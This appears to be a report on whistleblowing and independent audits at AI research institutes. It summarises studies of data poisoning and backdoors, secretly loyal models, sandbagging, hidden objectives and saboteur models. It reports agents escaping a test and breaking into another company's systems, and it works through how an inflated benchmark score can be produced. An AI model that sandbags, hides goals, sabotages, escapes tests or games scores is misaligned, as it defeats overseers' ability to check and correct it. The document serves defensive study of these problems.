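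Paying for legal help can be harder than getting advice. AIWI's *Get help with your legal fees* estimates that legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, though this seems to be based mainly on American cases. Of the three funds it describes, LASST pays legal costs in AI safety cases, but only for legal issues in the US. Psst and The Signals Network work internationally and can also help with living expenses, security and mental health care. None of the three will support someone who obtained information illegally, so a researcher who used a colleague's password might be refused.

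Psst also runs an encrypted "Safe", where people can leave a concern until it matches someone else's. This could help if an annotation firm had supplied doctored records to several institutes and each researcher knew of only one batch. Psst is small. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* reported that it had five employees and a network of lawyers who work for free or for a share of any award. Leaving a concern in the Safe does not count as a report under the Directive, so the researcher should not delay a formal report while waiting for a match.

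### Choosing a channel for the institute example

The best order depends on who can stop the harm and who has the power to investigate. The table assumes the institute's director and its reporting office are not involved. If they are, the researcher should go straight to the outside channel. In the hospital case, the researcher should also alert the hospital, because it can suspend the trial the same day. The hospital's own reporting channel is preferable if it accepts outsiders.

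| Version | First channel | Second channel | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model never leaves the laboratory | The institute's integrity office, with a copy to its legal reporting channel | The national external authority if national law covers the case, otherwise the funder | There is probably no breach of EU law, but the institute can correct the score and the funder can insist on it |
| The institute publishes the weights | The institute's legal reporting channel | The AI Office's whistleblower tool if the institute trained the base model; the consumer authority if there are signs that the favoured company paid | The institute can withdraw the model and secure the evidence fastest; the AI Office can act only if the institute is a provider and has broken one of its duties |
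| A hospital tries the model on patients' data | The medical device authority if doctors act on the answers, or the data protection authority if the hospital uses only stored records | The other of these two authorities, if its rules also apply | Patients may be at risk, and both sets of rules already apply |
| The false score goes into an EU grant report | OLAF | The EU agency that awarded the grant | OLAF accepts anonymous reports, can copy the records and must pass suspected crimes to the EPPO; the agency can stop the final payment |

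## What is known about whether whistleblowing works

Whether whistleblowing works depends on whether insiders report what they see, whether they suffer for it, and whether anyone then corrects the wrongdoing. Surveys suggest that most witnesses stay silent, and more than half of the whistleblowers in one sample of well-known cases suffered retaliation. The evidence on whether reports lead to correction is weaker, and there is very little evidence of any kind about whistleblowing in AI research.

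### Thirty well-known cases

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) is meant to help governments design an office that receives and investigates reports about AI. Beri and Baker drew the cases at random from lists of notable whistleblowers compiled by the Government Accountability Project and Wikipedia. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries, with intelligence and energy the most common. About three-quarters took place in the United States.

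They spent 90 to 180 minutes on a typical case, reading interviews, news reports and academic work, and filled in 58 fields about the person, the organisation, the wrongdoing, the reports and the motives. They marked points as unclear when the sources did not settle them, so many of their results are ranges. For example, 17 people certainly suffered retaliation and another three may have.

| What Beri and Baker counted | Cases out of 30 |
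|---|---|
| Worked for the organisation responsible | At least 27 |
| Made their first report inside the organisation | 15 |
| Made their last report to an outsider | At least 25 |
| Sought anonymity | 4, of whom 2 lost it |
| Suffered retaliation | 17 to 20 |
| Lost their job unfairly | 6 to 9 |
| Suffered harm to their career | 13 to 17 |
| Gained in their career | 5 to 9 |
| Had a moral motive, among others | At least 26 |
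| Had a grudge | At least 10 |
| Feared retaliation before reporting | At least 13 |
| Doubted that anyone would act | At least 12 |

Beri and Baker make ten recommendations. They would pay whistleblowers a large share of any fine, and set fines high enough to outweigh the gain from breaking the law. They would also outlaw retaliation and offer witness protection to people who receive violent threats. In their view, the office that receives reports should accept anonymous ones, secure its computers, and have enough staff and money. It should also publicise itself, earn trust through endorsements and visible resources, and advise people who are unsure whether they have seen a violation.

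The sample supports some of this advice much better than the rest. It contains only famous cases in which the whistleblower exposed something, and Beri and Baker acknowledge that it leaves out people who failed or never reported. They made notes on colleagues who had stayed silent, but found the notes too sparse and imprecise to publish. Without a comparison with people who didn't report, nobody can tell from these cases whether money, anonymity or legal protection makes people more likely to report. The sample is also small. Even if it were a random draw from all whistleblowers, 17 cases of retaliation out of 30 would be compatible with a true retaliation rate anywhere from about 39% to 73%.

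The advice on retaliation has the most direct support, because many people in the sample feared retaliation and then experienced it. Only four people sought anonymity, so the advice on that has little direct support, though Beri and Baker reasonably point out that anonymous whistleblowers seldom become famous.

The people in the sample also differ from the postdoctoral researcher in the institute example. Their median age was 44, most worked for organisations with more than 10,000 employees, and about 80% of the insiders were mid-level staff or executives. Only one case involved a non-profit.

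### Whether insiders report

The European Economic and Social Committee (EESC), which represents employers, unions and civil society in EU policymaking, cites a 2017 Eurobarometer survey in its *Evaluation of the Whistleblower Protection Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2026). In the survey, 5% of Europeans said they had experienced or witnessed corruption, and 81% of those had not reported it. The EESC attributes this mainly to fear of retaliation. The survey is only a rough guide to what AI researchers would do, because it predates the Directive and asked the general public about corruption, which is usually easier to recognise than a doctored dataset.

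Reporting has probably increased since then. Between January and March 2026, 40 organisations in Denmark, France, Italy, Latvia and Romania answered an EESC questionnaire. Nineteen thought reporting had grown since their country adopted the Directive, one thought it had not, and 20 did not know. Latvia recorded 409 reports in 2024, 4% more than the year before, while France's anti-corruption agency recorded a rise of 180%.

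Whistleblowing claims at employment tribunals in the United Kingdom have risen sharply, but the rise is hard to interpret. Hodge (2026), in *UK experts divided over sudden rise in whistleblower reports*, found experts unsure whether the cause was better reporting channels, worse management, or AI tools that make it quicker to write a complaint. People who go to a tribunal usually say that their employer has punished them, so more claims could also mean more retaliation. Within a company, however, many reports may be a good sign. U4, an anti-corruption research centre in Norway, cites work by Stubben and Welch (2020) that linked more internal reports to fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits, though this may be because well-run companies have both more reports and fewer fines.

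Even many specialists do not know about the reporting channels. Only 15 of the 40 organisations in the EESC's questionnaire knew about the EU institutions' reporting tools, and none of the 15 had used one.

Interviews with AI workers have found problems with internal reporting systems, but apparently no published survey shows how common these problems are. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies* draws on conversations with current and former staff of leading AI companies, many of whom did not know, understand or trust their employer's reporting system. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. Another expected that using it would lead to "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal.

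AIWI and Coventry University have designed an anonymous survey for staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. It asks which reporting channels they know and what stops them from speaking up. The organisers check that the anonymous respondents are genuine partly by asking questions that only insiders could easily answer. The results do not seem to have appeared by early December 2026, and the survey does not cover universities or public institutes.

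Companies could fill part of the gap in evidence by publishing how often staff use their channels and what happens as a result. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, in late 2025 OpenAI was the only major AI company that published its whistleblowing policy, but it had not committed to publishing such figures.

### What happens to people who report

The European evidence from 2026 suggests that retaliation is often less visible than dismissal. Interviewees in the VoiceGuard project's 48 interviews, summarised by Nowers, described isolation, bullying and blacklisting. Organisations typically tried to discredit the whistleblower before investigating the report. NEIWA told the Commission in April 2026 that lost opportunities and stalled careers are particularly hard to prove. These are also the most likely forms of retaliation in a research group.

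Few of the 40 organisations that the EESC questioned were confident that the legal remedies work. Asked how far authorities and courts enforce the measures against retaliation, four answered "to a large extent", seven said moderately, 14 said to some extent, two said not at all and 13 were unsure. In France, seven of nine chose "to some extent", although French law is among the strongest on paper.

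There is much less evidence about people who report research misconduct, and the best-known surveys are American and old. Lubalin and Matheson (1999), in *The fallout*, surveyed people who had reported scientific misconduct and people who had been cleared of it. Many in both groups said their careers had suffered. Nobody seems to have produced comparable recent figures for European institutes.

A study by Kesselheim and colleagues (2010), which Beri and Baker cite, examined a setting closer to research institutes than most whistleblowing studies do. It covered 26 people who had reported fraud by pharmaceutical companies, and 13 described stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

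Winning a legal case does not always undo the harm to a whistleblower. In a 2026 collection of cases from AI and large technology companies, AIWI describes Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety concerns at Tesla. He won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but is still unemployed.

### Whether reports lead to correction

When the EESC asked whether reports regularly lead to investigations, disciplinary measures or corrections, 19 of the 40 organisations said yes, four said no and 17 did not know. None of the four Romanian respondents said yes. The largest group of respondents, 13 of the 40, were public authorities, some of which handle reports themselves and may judge the results favourably. A yes also does not necessarily mean that errors were corrected, since an institute could investigate the scoring script and discipline someone but leave the 80% figure on its website.

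NEIWA's *Results of the Working group on Whistleblower's reports* (2025) is based on answers from 28 of its members, only nine of which could say what share of their anonymous reports led to an investigation. Among those nine, the share was much higher where the authority could write back to the anonymous person. This is plausible, because the most common difficulty with anonymous reports was missing information, and an authority that can write back can ask for it. Nine authorities are too few to measure the effect, but a channel with a secure inbox is still the better choice for a researcher who wants to stay anonymous.

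In all six of AIWI's named cases, the person raised the matter first inside the company and later outside it, and the company changed something. Jack Poulson, for example, spent about a month asking questions inside Google about a censored search engine for China. He then resigned and campaigned against the project, which Google ended. AIWI chose its cases from more than 70 and relied on public sources, so cases in which nothing changed would have been easy to miss. One person's influence is also hard to separate from that of the press, politicians and colleagues.

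AIWI adds 16 cases in which insiders spoke anonymously to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. In one, which resembles the inflated score in the institute example, Meta allegedly submitted a specially optimised version of a model to benchmarks instead of the version it released. Another case shows the limits of anonymity. OpenAI's security team reportedly used a special version of ChatGPT, with access to internal messages and documents, to work out who could have leaked information to the press.

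### Paying whistleblowers

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, pays some whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the fines that result from their information. Beri and Baker report that this programme led to more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023, though some of the cases might have come to light without a reward.

Research on motives moderately supports rewarding whistleblowers. Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's review of experiments, which found that money makes people more likely to report, but found conflicting evidence on whether payment weakens moral motives. In Beri and Baker's own sample, at least eight people had some financial motive, although only four used a procedure that could have paid them. The 26 pharmaceutical whistleblowers could all expect 15% to 25% of the money recovered, yet they named integrity, justice and altruism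 as their main reasons. People may, however, prefer to describe themselves as having such motives.

Critics worry that rewards attract false reports. The SEC received about 24,980 tips in its 2024 financial year and paid 47 people, roughly one for every 530 tips, although many awards relate to tips from earlier years. Beri and Baker answer that useless tips do little harm if the office rejects them. False tips are dangerous when they succeed, because a company that expects a fine whatever it does has less reason to obey the law. The office therefore needs enough skilled staff to reject false tips, and critics say the SEC's team of 30 to 50 is far too small.

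Rewards can also change when and where people report. The US Justice Department pays only for information it does not already have. The law firm Debevoise warns in *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026) that this makes employees more likely to go to the department without telling their employer first. The institute would then lose the chance to stop a release the same day. But a reward that grows with the fine tempts people to wait until the harm is larger. For example, a researcher might earn nothing for reporting a false score before the institute claims its grant payment, but a lot for reporting it afterwards.

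European countries have been reluctant to pay whistleblowers. The Directive does not require rewards, and French law denies protection to people who receive direct payment for a report. NEIWA asks for legal aid, psychological support and temporary income for whistleblowers who lose their pay. Some of its members would use money from fines to compensate whistleblowers for their losses, and a few countries already fund support from fines and have received good feedback.

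For research institutes, compensation seems a better choice than rewards. If the EU recovered a €200,000 grant payment that the institute had obtained with the false score, a reward on the SEC's scale would be €20,000 to €60,000, which might not make up for a lost career. If the model never left the laboratory, there would probably be no fine to share. The argument for rewards is stronger at large AI companies, where the possible fines and the salaries at risk are much higher. Beri and Baker suggest paying more than the SEC does in such cases, but always less than the fine, since otherwise a whistleblower and a wrongdoer could stage a breach and split the profit.

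### What insiders can know about a hidden alteration

In at least 90% of Beri and Baker's cases, the whistleblower understood the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. Such understanding would be unusual for a hidden alteration to an AI system, because one person can change 250 records in an afternoon without help. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) considered whistleblower programmes as a way to check whether states keep to rules on large AI projects. They judged it unclear how well such programmes would work, because that depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they are.

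The chance that someone reports an alteration depends on how many people know about it. Suppose that each person who knows has a 19% chance of reporting it, the rate in the Eurobarometer survey, and decides independently. The chance of at least one report is then 65% if five people know, 19% if only one person besides the culprit knows, and practically zero if the culprit acted alone. Colleagues influence one another, so the figure for five is probably too high.

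Using a supplier makes the problem worse because it divides the evidence between organisations. An annotator at the firm remembers some of their own choices but may never see the delivered file, while a researcher at the institute sees that file but usually not the original choices. In the institute example, the researcher could compare the two. If the firm had supplied only the final records, all 250 might have looked like ordinary preferences, and the institute's staff would have had nothing to report. Better legal protection cannot help people who have noticed nothing, which is one reason to consider independent audits as well.

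Outside officials may be unable to interpret the evidence, as may an institute's own lawyers. Danish officials told the EESC that their whistleblower unit cannot have technical expertise in every field the law covers, and that it sometimes consults specialist authorities. Most investigators understand a bribe or a forged invoice but not a list of reversed preference records, and an official who does not understand the list may close a sound case.

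### Mistaken accusations in small groups

Odd results in AI research usually have innocent causes, so even careful people will sometimes wrongly suspect manipulation. A second opinion before any accusation can remove most of these mistakes. Suppose, as an invented example, that manipulation causes ten of every 1,000 strange scores. A researcher who recognises nine of those ten but misjudges 5% of the innocent scores would also have about 50 mistaken suspicions. If a second expert with the same error rates independently checked all the suspected scores, about eight correct suspicions and two or three mistaken ones would remain.

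In a small group, leaving names out of a report may not protect the innocent. If only two people maintain the scoring script, a report that someone tampered with it accuses both. They may also be the only colleagues who can explain the script, so the investigation could halt the group's work. Lubalin and Matheson's survey suggests that being cleared does not fully undo the damage. A doctoral student under suspicion for six months could miss a fellowship deadline and have no way to make up for it.

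Close ties can also protect wrongdoers. An Italian trade union representative told the EESC that personal relationships in small firms may hinder investigations and corrective action. A six-person research group has the same problem, which is another reason to have an outside expert rerun the script on the saved answers before anyone questions the group.

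## What an audit of outside contributions to training can find

Staff cannot report an alteration that none of them has noticed, so someone may have to look for it. An independent audit is done by people who neither made nor paid for the contribution and who have enough access to check it. Their findings depend mostly on which records the institute kept. In the institute example, a simple program could pick out all 250 altered preference records in minutes if the annotators' original choices survive. An auditor with only the finished model would probably miss the alteration unless they already suspected the company it favours.

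### Contributions and the records they should leave

Outsiders can contribute at every stage of training, and each kind of contribution needs a different record. The table includes training environments, which are simulated tasks, such as repairing a faulty program, in which a model practises and receives rewards.

| Contribution | Record it should leave |
|---|---|
| Web pages and purchased data | Web address or seller, date of collection, licence, the filters the institute used, and a copy of what remained |
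| Preference labels | A code for the annotator, the time, the instructions in force, the original choice, and the reason for any later correction |
| Text generated by another model | The model's name and version, its system prompt, the questions it received, and how anyone selected among its answers |
| Base models | Publisher, exact version, cryptographic hash of the weights file, and what the publisher discloses about its training |
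| Training environments | Version and edit history of the code, and the rewards it gave during training |

Records are usually weakest for base models. An institute that downloads a base model also takes on every contribution made to its training, and most publishers of open-weight models withhold the training data. Without that data, the audit can establish only which model file the institute used.

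Auditors may need to pay more attention to preference labels than to web pages. An annotation firm delivers its labels directly to the developer, while a stranger who plants text on the web cannot control whether it gets through the developer's filters. IAPS thinks developers probably vet the data for later training stages less carefully, because they expect tampering on the public web and may underestimate the risk from insiders.

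### How small a contribution can matter

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested researchers' earlier assumption that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would be an enormous amount for a large model. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 doctored documents into the data, which taught the models to write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. A hidden behaviour that a cue switches on is called a backdoor.

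The backdoor did not work with 100 documents, but 250 were enough at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Souly and colleagues found a similar pattern in fine-tuning, where the number of doctored examples mattered far more than the amount of clean data, even when they raised the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples.

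The institute example also has 250 altered items, but the experiment does not show that they would be enough. The experiment used whole documents, about 1,680 tokens long on average, and a crude behaviour that is easy to learn. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the further training that turns a base model into a chatbot, though in a related test, more training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor. They also left open whether more complicated behaviour needs more data.

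Training a model to favour something only under particular conditions probably takes more examples than training it to give a fixed response. Lamerton and Roger needed fewer than 900 examples to make a model with 7 billion weights produce a fixed sentence every time it saw a fixed phrase. To make the same model favour a politician only under particular conditions, they needed a file of about 60,000 conversations, and it did so in only about 70% of suitable conversations. So 250 altered preference records might well have no effect on a real model's product advice.

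#### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some data can pass on a preference that no reader would see in it. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues. They told one model, the teacher, to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and had it continue lists of numbers. They then trained a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. The student sometimes took on the teacher's obsession, for example by naming the cat as its favourite animal. Cloud and colleagues found the effect in several of OpenAI's models and in a small Qwen model, and another group found it in one of Google's Gemma models.

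A student model sometimes learns a preference related to the one its teacher was told to have, rather than the same one. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports tests with 30 favourite colours, in which students often became more likely to choose the teacher's colour or a related one. An auditor who finds an odd preference in a student might therefore look for the wrong preference in the teacher.

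These experiments concern mild preferences for animals and colours, and do not show that a list of numbers could make a model promote a company's printers. The effect also occurs only under certain conditions. According to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026), it involves a teacher and a student that start out identical. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small set of added weights. If that is right, institutes that fine-tune in other ways have less to worry about.

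Any generated text should therefore come with a record of which model wrote it. If that model shares an origin with the institute's own, reading the text is a poor check, because people cannot see the relevant patterns. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* reports that comparing a model's internal activity before and after training on such text can reveal the new behaviour. Preference labels that people chose themselves do not raise this problem, though a model may have written the answers they compared.

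### Inventory, origin and signatures

An audit starts with an inventory of every outside contribution and the training runs that used it. The auditor then checks this list against the training logs, because someone who wanted to avoid an audit could leave their data off it. If the annotation firm's invoices cover 1,000,000 records but the logs show that the model trained on 1,000,400, someone has to explain the other 400.

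Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, includes a tamper-proof record of all training data in its preferred defence. The developer could filter the data before training, and auditors could search it afterwards. According to the note, the leading AI companies probably do neither in a tamper-proof way and rely on audits of the finished model. In a common design for such a record, each entry contains a hash of the previous one, so changing an old entry breaks the match with everything after it. The institute should still lodge the latest hash with an outsider, because anyone who controlled the whole log could rebuild it.

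Next, the auditor traces each contribution to its origin. For the preference records, this means comparing the delivered file with what the annotators chose. A program can compare all 1,000,000 pairs and list the differences, so the auditor does not need to take a sample. Some differences may be innocent, since a firm can have good reasons to correct mistakes, but 250 corrections that all favour one company would need an explanation.

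If only the firm holds the annotators' original choices, the person who altered the delivered file may have altered those too. An institute can guard against this by having the annotation website send it a copy of each choice as the annotator makes it. Without such copies, the auditor could ask some annotators to judge their old comparisons again. A few reversals would mean little, because people change their minds, but reversals that all pointed in the same direction would suggest tampering.

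Hashes and signatures show whether a file is the one somebody approved. To sign a file, the supplier combines the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the result with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the holder of the secret key vouched for this exact file. IAPS considers signed checkpoints, the versions of a model that developers save during training, the most promising defence against someone swapping the real weights for others. It considers crude damage to the weights easier to spot, because developers can compare the model's error rate with those recorded at earlier checkpoints.

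A valid signature does not show that a file's contents are honest. If somebody at the annotation firm altered the 250 records before the firm signed the file, the signature would still be valid. It would still help to establish where the alteration happened. If the signed file contained the altered records, that would largely clear the institute's own staff, whereas a clean signed file and an altered training copy would point to someone inside the institute. Similarly, a matching hash for a base model shows that the institute has the file the publisher released, but not what the publisher put in it.

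### Reading a sample

If the original choices no longer exist, people may have to read the records and judge whether each choice makes sense. Nobody can read 1,000,000 of them, so the auditor draws a random sample. Each draw has a 0.99975 chance of missing the altered records. The probability that a sample of 1,000 contains at least one of them is therefore

1 − (1 − 0.00025)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

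For a 95% chance, the auditor needs about 12,000 records, even if the reviewer recognises every altered record. The table also shows the chances if the reviewer recognises only half of them, and how long the review would take at one minute a record.

| Records in the sample | Chance of finding one, if the reviewer recognises all | Chance of finding one, if the reviewer recognises half | Reading time |
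|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 22% | 12% | 17 hours |
| 4,000 | 63% | 39% | 67 hours |
| 12,000 | 95% | 78% | 200 hours |
| 24,000 | 99.8% | 95% | 400 hours |

A reviewer may recognise fewer than half of the altered records they read, because an altered record looks like a choice that some people would honestly make. Annotators also make mistakes and have unusual tastes. If one record in 20 looks wrong for innocent reasons, a sample of 12,000 would contain about 600 odd-looking records and only about three altered ones, and the reviewer could read all three without suspecting them.

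Sampling web data is practically useless for finding doctored documents. If the clean documents used to train the largest models in the study by Souly and colleagues were as long as the 250 doctored ones, an auditor would have to read about 1.9 million documents for a 95% chance of finding at least one doctored document.

#### Counting instead of reading

Counting records can reveal a pattern that no single record shows. Suppose 5,000 of the preference records compare an answer that recommends the favoured company with one that does not, and annotators originally chose the company's answer half the time. Changing 250 of the other choices to favour the company would raise its total from 2,500 to 2,750, or from 50% to 55%. Chance alone would rarely move the total by more than about 70, so the company would stand out even if the auditor made the same count for hundreds of other companies.

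A company might stand out because it makes good printers, so the auditor would compare its figure with records from another annotation firm, then examine the company's records more closely. The auditor also has to count the right thing, because sorting the records by company would not reveal an alteration that favoured a political opinion.

#### Letting a model read everything

Software can read every record, but false alarms become a problem when few records have been altered. Lamerton and Roger had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, in samples of 100 training conversations. When one conversation in eight came from the doctored set, five of the seven with the top rating were doctored. When one in 32 did, only one of the three with the top rating was doctored.

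In each of the three diluted mixtures, two innocent conversations also received the top rating, about 2% of the innocent ones. At that rate, a check of the institute's 1,000,000 records would raise about 20,000 false alarms and find at most 250 alterations. The samples are very small, so the true rate could be quite different. But the doctored conversations encouraged extreme acts such as political violence, which should be much easier for a model to flag than a preference for a brand of printer.

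Some alterations to training data go undetected even when the reviewer knows what to look for. IAPS cites *Phantom Transfer*, a 2026 experiment in which a judge model was told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced, but still failed to filter out the doctored data.

### Training with and without the contribution

To measure a contribution's effect, an auditor can train one model with it and another without it. Preference records are used late in training, so if the institute saved the model just before that stage, both runs can start from there. For a model the size of the smaller Apertus, one pass through the records would take roughly 1/14,000 of the computation used to train the base model. Repeating the runs several times and testing the results could still be too much for a small group.

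The auditor should train the comparison model on the same records with the suspicious choices restored or removed, because leaving out the firm's whole delivery would change many other things about the model. The auditor then asks both models the same product questions. If the alterations had raised the share of answers recommending the company from 20% to 25%, the auditor would need about 1,100 questions per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a smaller difference would take many more questions. The difference between the two models should also be larger than the difference between repeated training runs on identical data.

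An auditor who cannot retrain a model can compare the finished version with the one it started from. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, planted five backdoors in a small open model and tried several ways of turning the difference between the two versions into lists of words. Their best method, which examined the weights, ranked a word connected with the hidden behaviour in its top ten in 11 of 12 settings. However, they knew which word to look for. A real auditor would not, and might see nothing suspicious about the name of a printer company in a model trained on thousands of questions about shopping.

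Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained a control for each backdoor, using the same questions with normal answers. Two results that looked like successful detections also appeared in the controls. The methods had detected the subject of the training rather than anything wrong with it. An institute would face the same problem, since honest preference records also teach a model about products.

Some versions of the backdoors escaped the comparisons of outputs and internal activity, and others escaped the comparison of weights. No single method caught both kinds. Petrowitsch and colleagues cite theoretical work showing that a backdoor can in principle be undetectable, and conclude that "no detector can be complete". A clean result therefore gives some reassurance but no guarantee, and it is meaningless if somebody had already tampered with the starting model in the same way.

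### Testing the finished model

When the training data and earlier versions of a model are missing, auditors can examine only the finished model. Researchers use auditing games to study how well this works. One team plants a behaviour in a model, and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

In the best-known auditing game, Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit flaws in how reward models judge answers, and to keep this aim secret (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the aim, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the team that failed could only send the model questions and read its replies, while a successful team had the weights and the training data. This is weak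 evidence about the value of access, since only one team failed and it may have been less skilled or less lucky.

Anthropic researchers later replayed the game with AI agents, which can start afresh as often as needed. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reports that a single agent found the aim in 13% of attempts, and that pooling the findings of many agents raised this to 42%. Single agents tended to fix on an early guess. Success depended heavily on tools that read the model's internal activity and on a search through its training data. In one run, an agent came to suspect from the internal activity that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by asking it questions. The researchers had developed the agents on the same game, so the agents may succeed less often with an unfamiliar model.

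#### Models with a planted loyalty

If the altered records in the institute example worked, the model would be secretly loyal to one company. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* is the closest test of whether questions alone can expose such a loyalty. Lamerton and Roger built loyal models in three sizes, the largest with 32 billion weights, and tried five ways of questioning them, with 30 replies for each. Auditors who knew that a secret loyalty might exist, but not whom it served, found nothing in any model, even when they knew what triggered it. Once they knew whom it served, the best method exposed the loyalty in 7% to 17% of replies, depending on the model.

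Strong prompting creates the opposite problem, because it can make an unaltered model look loyal. When an automated auditor knew both the favoured politician and the conditions, it drew out loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of its audits of the main models. But it also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits of a small, unaltered model. Comparing answers about different politicians helped to distinguish real loyalty from the effects of prompting. When Lamerton and Roger put the same kinds of questions about different politicians to one loyal model, 18% of the replies about the politician it favoured showed loyalty, against 4% to 8% for four others.

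An auditor in the institute example could do the same by asking the system for advice about the favoured company and then about each of its rivals, without changing the rest of the question. This would be a reasonable way to follow up a whistleblower's tip that names the company. Without a tip, the auditor would have to try many companies and many kinds of question, and each combination would add to the work.

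Sheshadri and colleagues tested a wider range of methods on 56 altered versions of a Llama model. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions, and had also been trained not to admit it. An AI investigator examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end. It succeeded in 35.5% of attempts using ordinary conversation, and in 58% using the best tool, which had a second model produce many different prompts. Tools that read the model's internal activity helped with some models but did worse overall than the best prompting tools.

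Success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour in. The average success rate across all the tools was 51% for the easiest type of model and 22% for the hardest, where no tool did much better than ordinary conversation. An auditor seldom knows which type they are examining. Every model in the test had a planted behaviour, so the test could not measure how often the investigator would wrongly report one in a model that had none.

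These results seem to conflict with the game by Marks and colleagues, in which access to the model's internals looked valuable. This may be partly because the investigator was a fairly small AI model that often ignored its tools or misread their output. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to use the tools better. The investigator also had no tool for searching the training data, which had been very useful in Anthropic's replay.

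#### Wrong accusations

Auditors can also wrongly conclude that a model has been manipulated. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run by researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and two other organisations. Auditors examined five models for sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Two of the models sandbagged, and the other three did not but had distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one of the five correctly. They had missed one of the sandbagging models and wrongly flagged all three that did not sandbag.

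The auditors then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models, and classified two of the five correctly. Showing a sandbagging model a single correct answer to a test question was enough to restore its full performance. But the same treatment sometimes improved models that were not sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove sandbagging. With one team of auditors and so few models, the game cannot give a general error rate.

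Anthropic had a much better result with models that did not hide what they were doing. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) gave a human auditor and an AI agent two hours to tell three models trained to sabotage the company from two harmless ones. The pair classified all five correctly. The agent alone would have caught only one saboteur. It had recorded and correctly flagged incriminating conversations with the other two, but these were lost among thousands of others when it wrote its summaries. The human found them by reading the conversations with the worst ratings. An institute that commissions an audit should therefore ask for the conversations as well as the summary.

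### The access an auditor needs

The access an auditor needs depends on what the auditor wants to find out. Goyal and colleagues trained small neural networks to act as auditors, and varied the auditor's size, how much of a model it could see and how many questions it could ask. More questions and a larger auditor helped more than seeing more of the model when the task was to measure whether the model treated two groups differently. Seeing more of the model was decisive for detecting whether a developer had passed off the answer to one question as the answer to another. Most of the models they audited were tiny, so the exact trade-offs may not hold for a chatbot.

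Testing whether the institute's model recommends a particular company more than its rivals resembles the first task. An outsider who suspects the right company could do it with a few thousand questions and no help from the institute. Finding the favoured company without already suspecting it is much harder, and the experiments give little reason to expect that questions alone would be enough.

*Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) observes that external researchers are commonly limited to querying a model, while the developer's own teams may see everything. Even an invited investigation can have narrow limits. After OpenAI agents escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI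 could remove any non-public information from their report.

In the institute example, an auditor should have the annotators' original choices, the delivered records, the training logs, and the models from before and after preference training. They also need enough computing time to repeat that stage. They could work on the institute's computers so that the firm's data and the annotators' personal details stay at the institute. The finished weights are already public, but an auditor would find the alteration much faster with the preference records, which only the institute and the firm can provide.

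## What an audit of outside contributions to scoring can find

Outsiders write most benchmarks and many graders, so an auditor has to check how an institute scored its model as well as how it trained it. In the institute example, counting the questions alone would reveal the false score. It is harder to show that a false score was deliberate, because honest mistakes can also produce one. Audits in 2026 found serious honest mistakes in several of the best-known benchmarks.

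### A false result and a false reward

If the annotation firm's script only produces the published result, it doesn't change the model, and the institute can correct the error by publishing the right figure, though some people may already have chosen the model because of the 80% figure.

A grader that supplies the training reward changes the model itself. If it gives slightly too many points to any answer that recommends the favoured company, the model will also favour that company after thousands of rounds of training. Repairing the grader then does not remove the bias from the model, so the institute has to retrain from an earlier saved version.

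Developers often use benchmark results to choose which version of a model to release, so a biased benchmark can influence which model people get without changing any weights. An institute may also use the same grader for training and for its published results. If that grader is faulty, a model that has learned to meet its criteria will score well, which hides the fault. The auditor should therefore mark the answers with a second grader from another source.

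### How dropping questions raises a score

The institute's model answered 760 of 1,000 questions correctly, but the script dropped 50 wrong answers and reported 760 out of 950. For a weaker model with 700 correct answers, the same trick would raise the score from the true 70.0% to 73.7% (700 out of 950).

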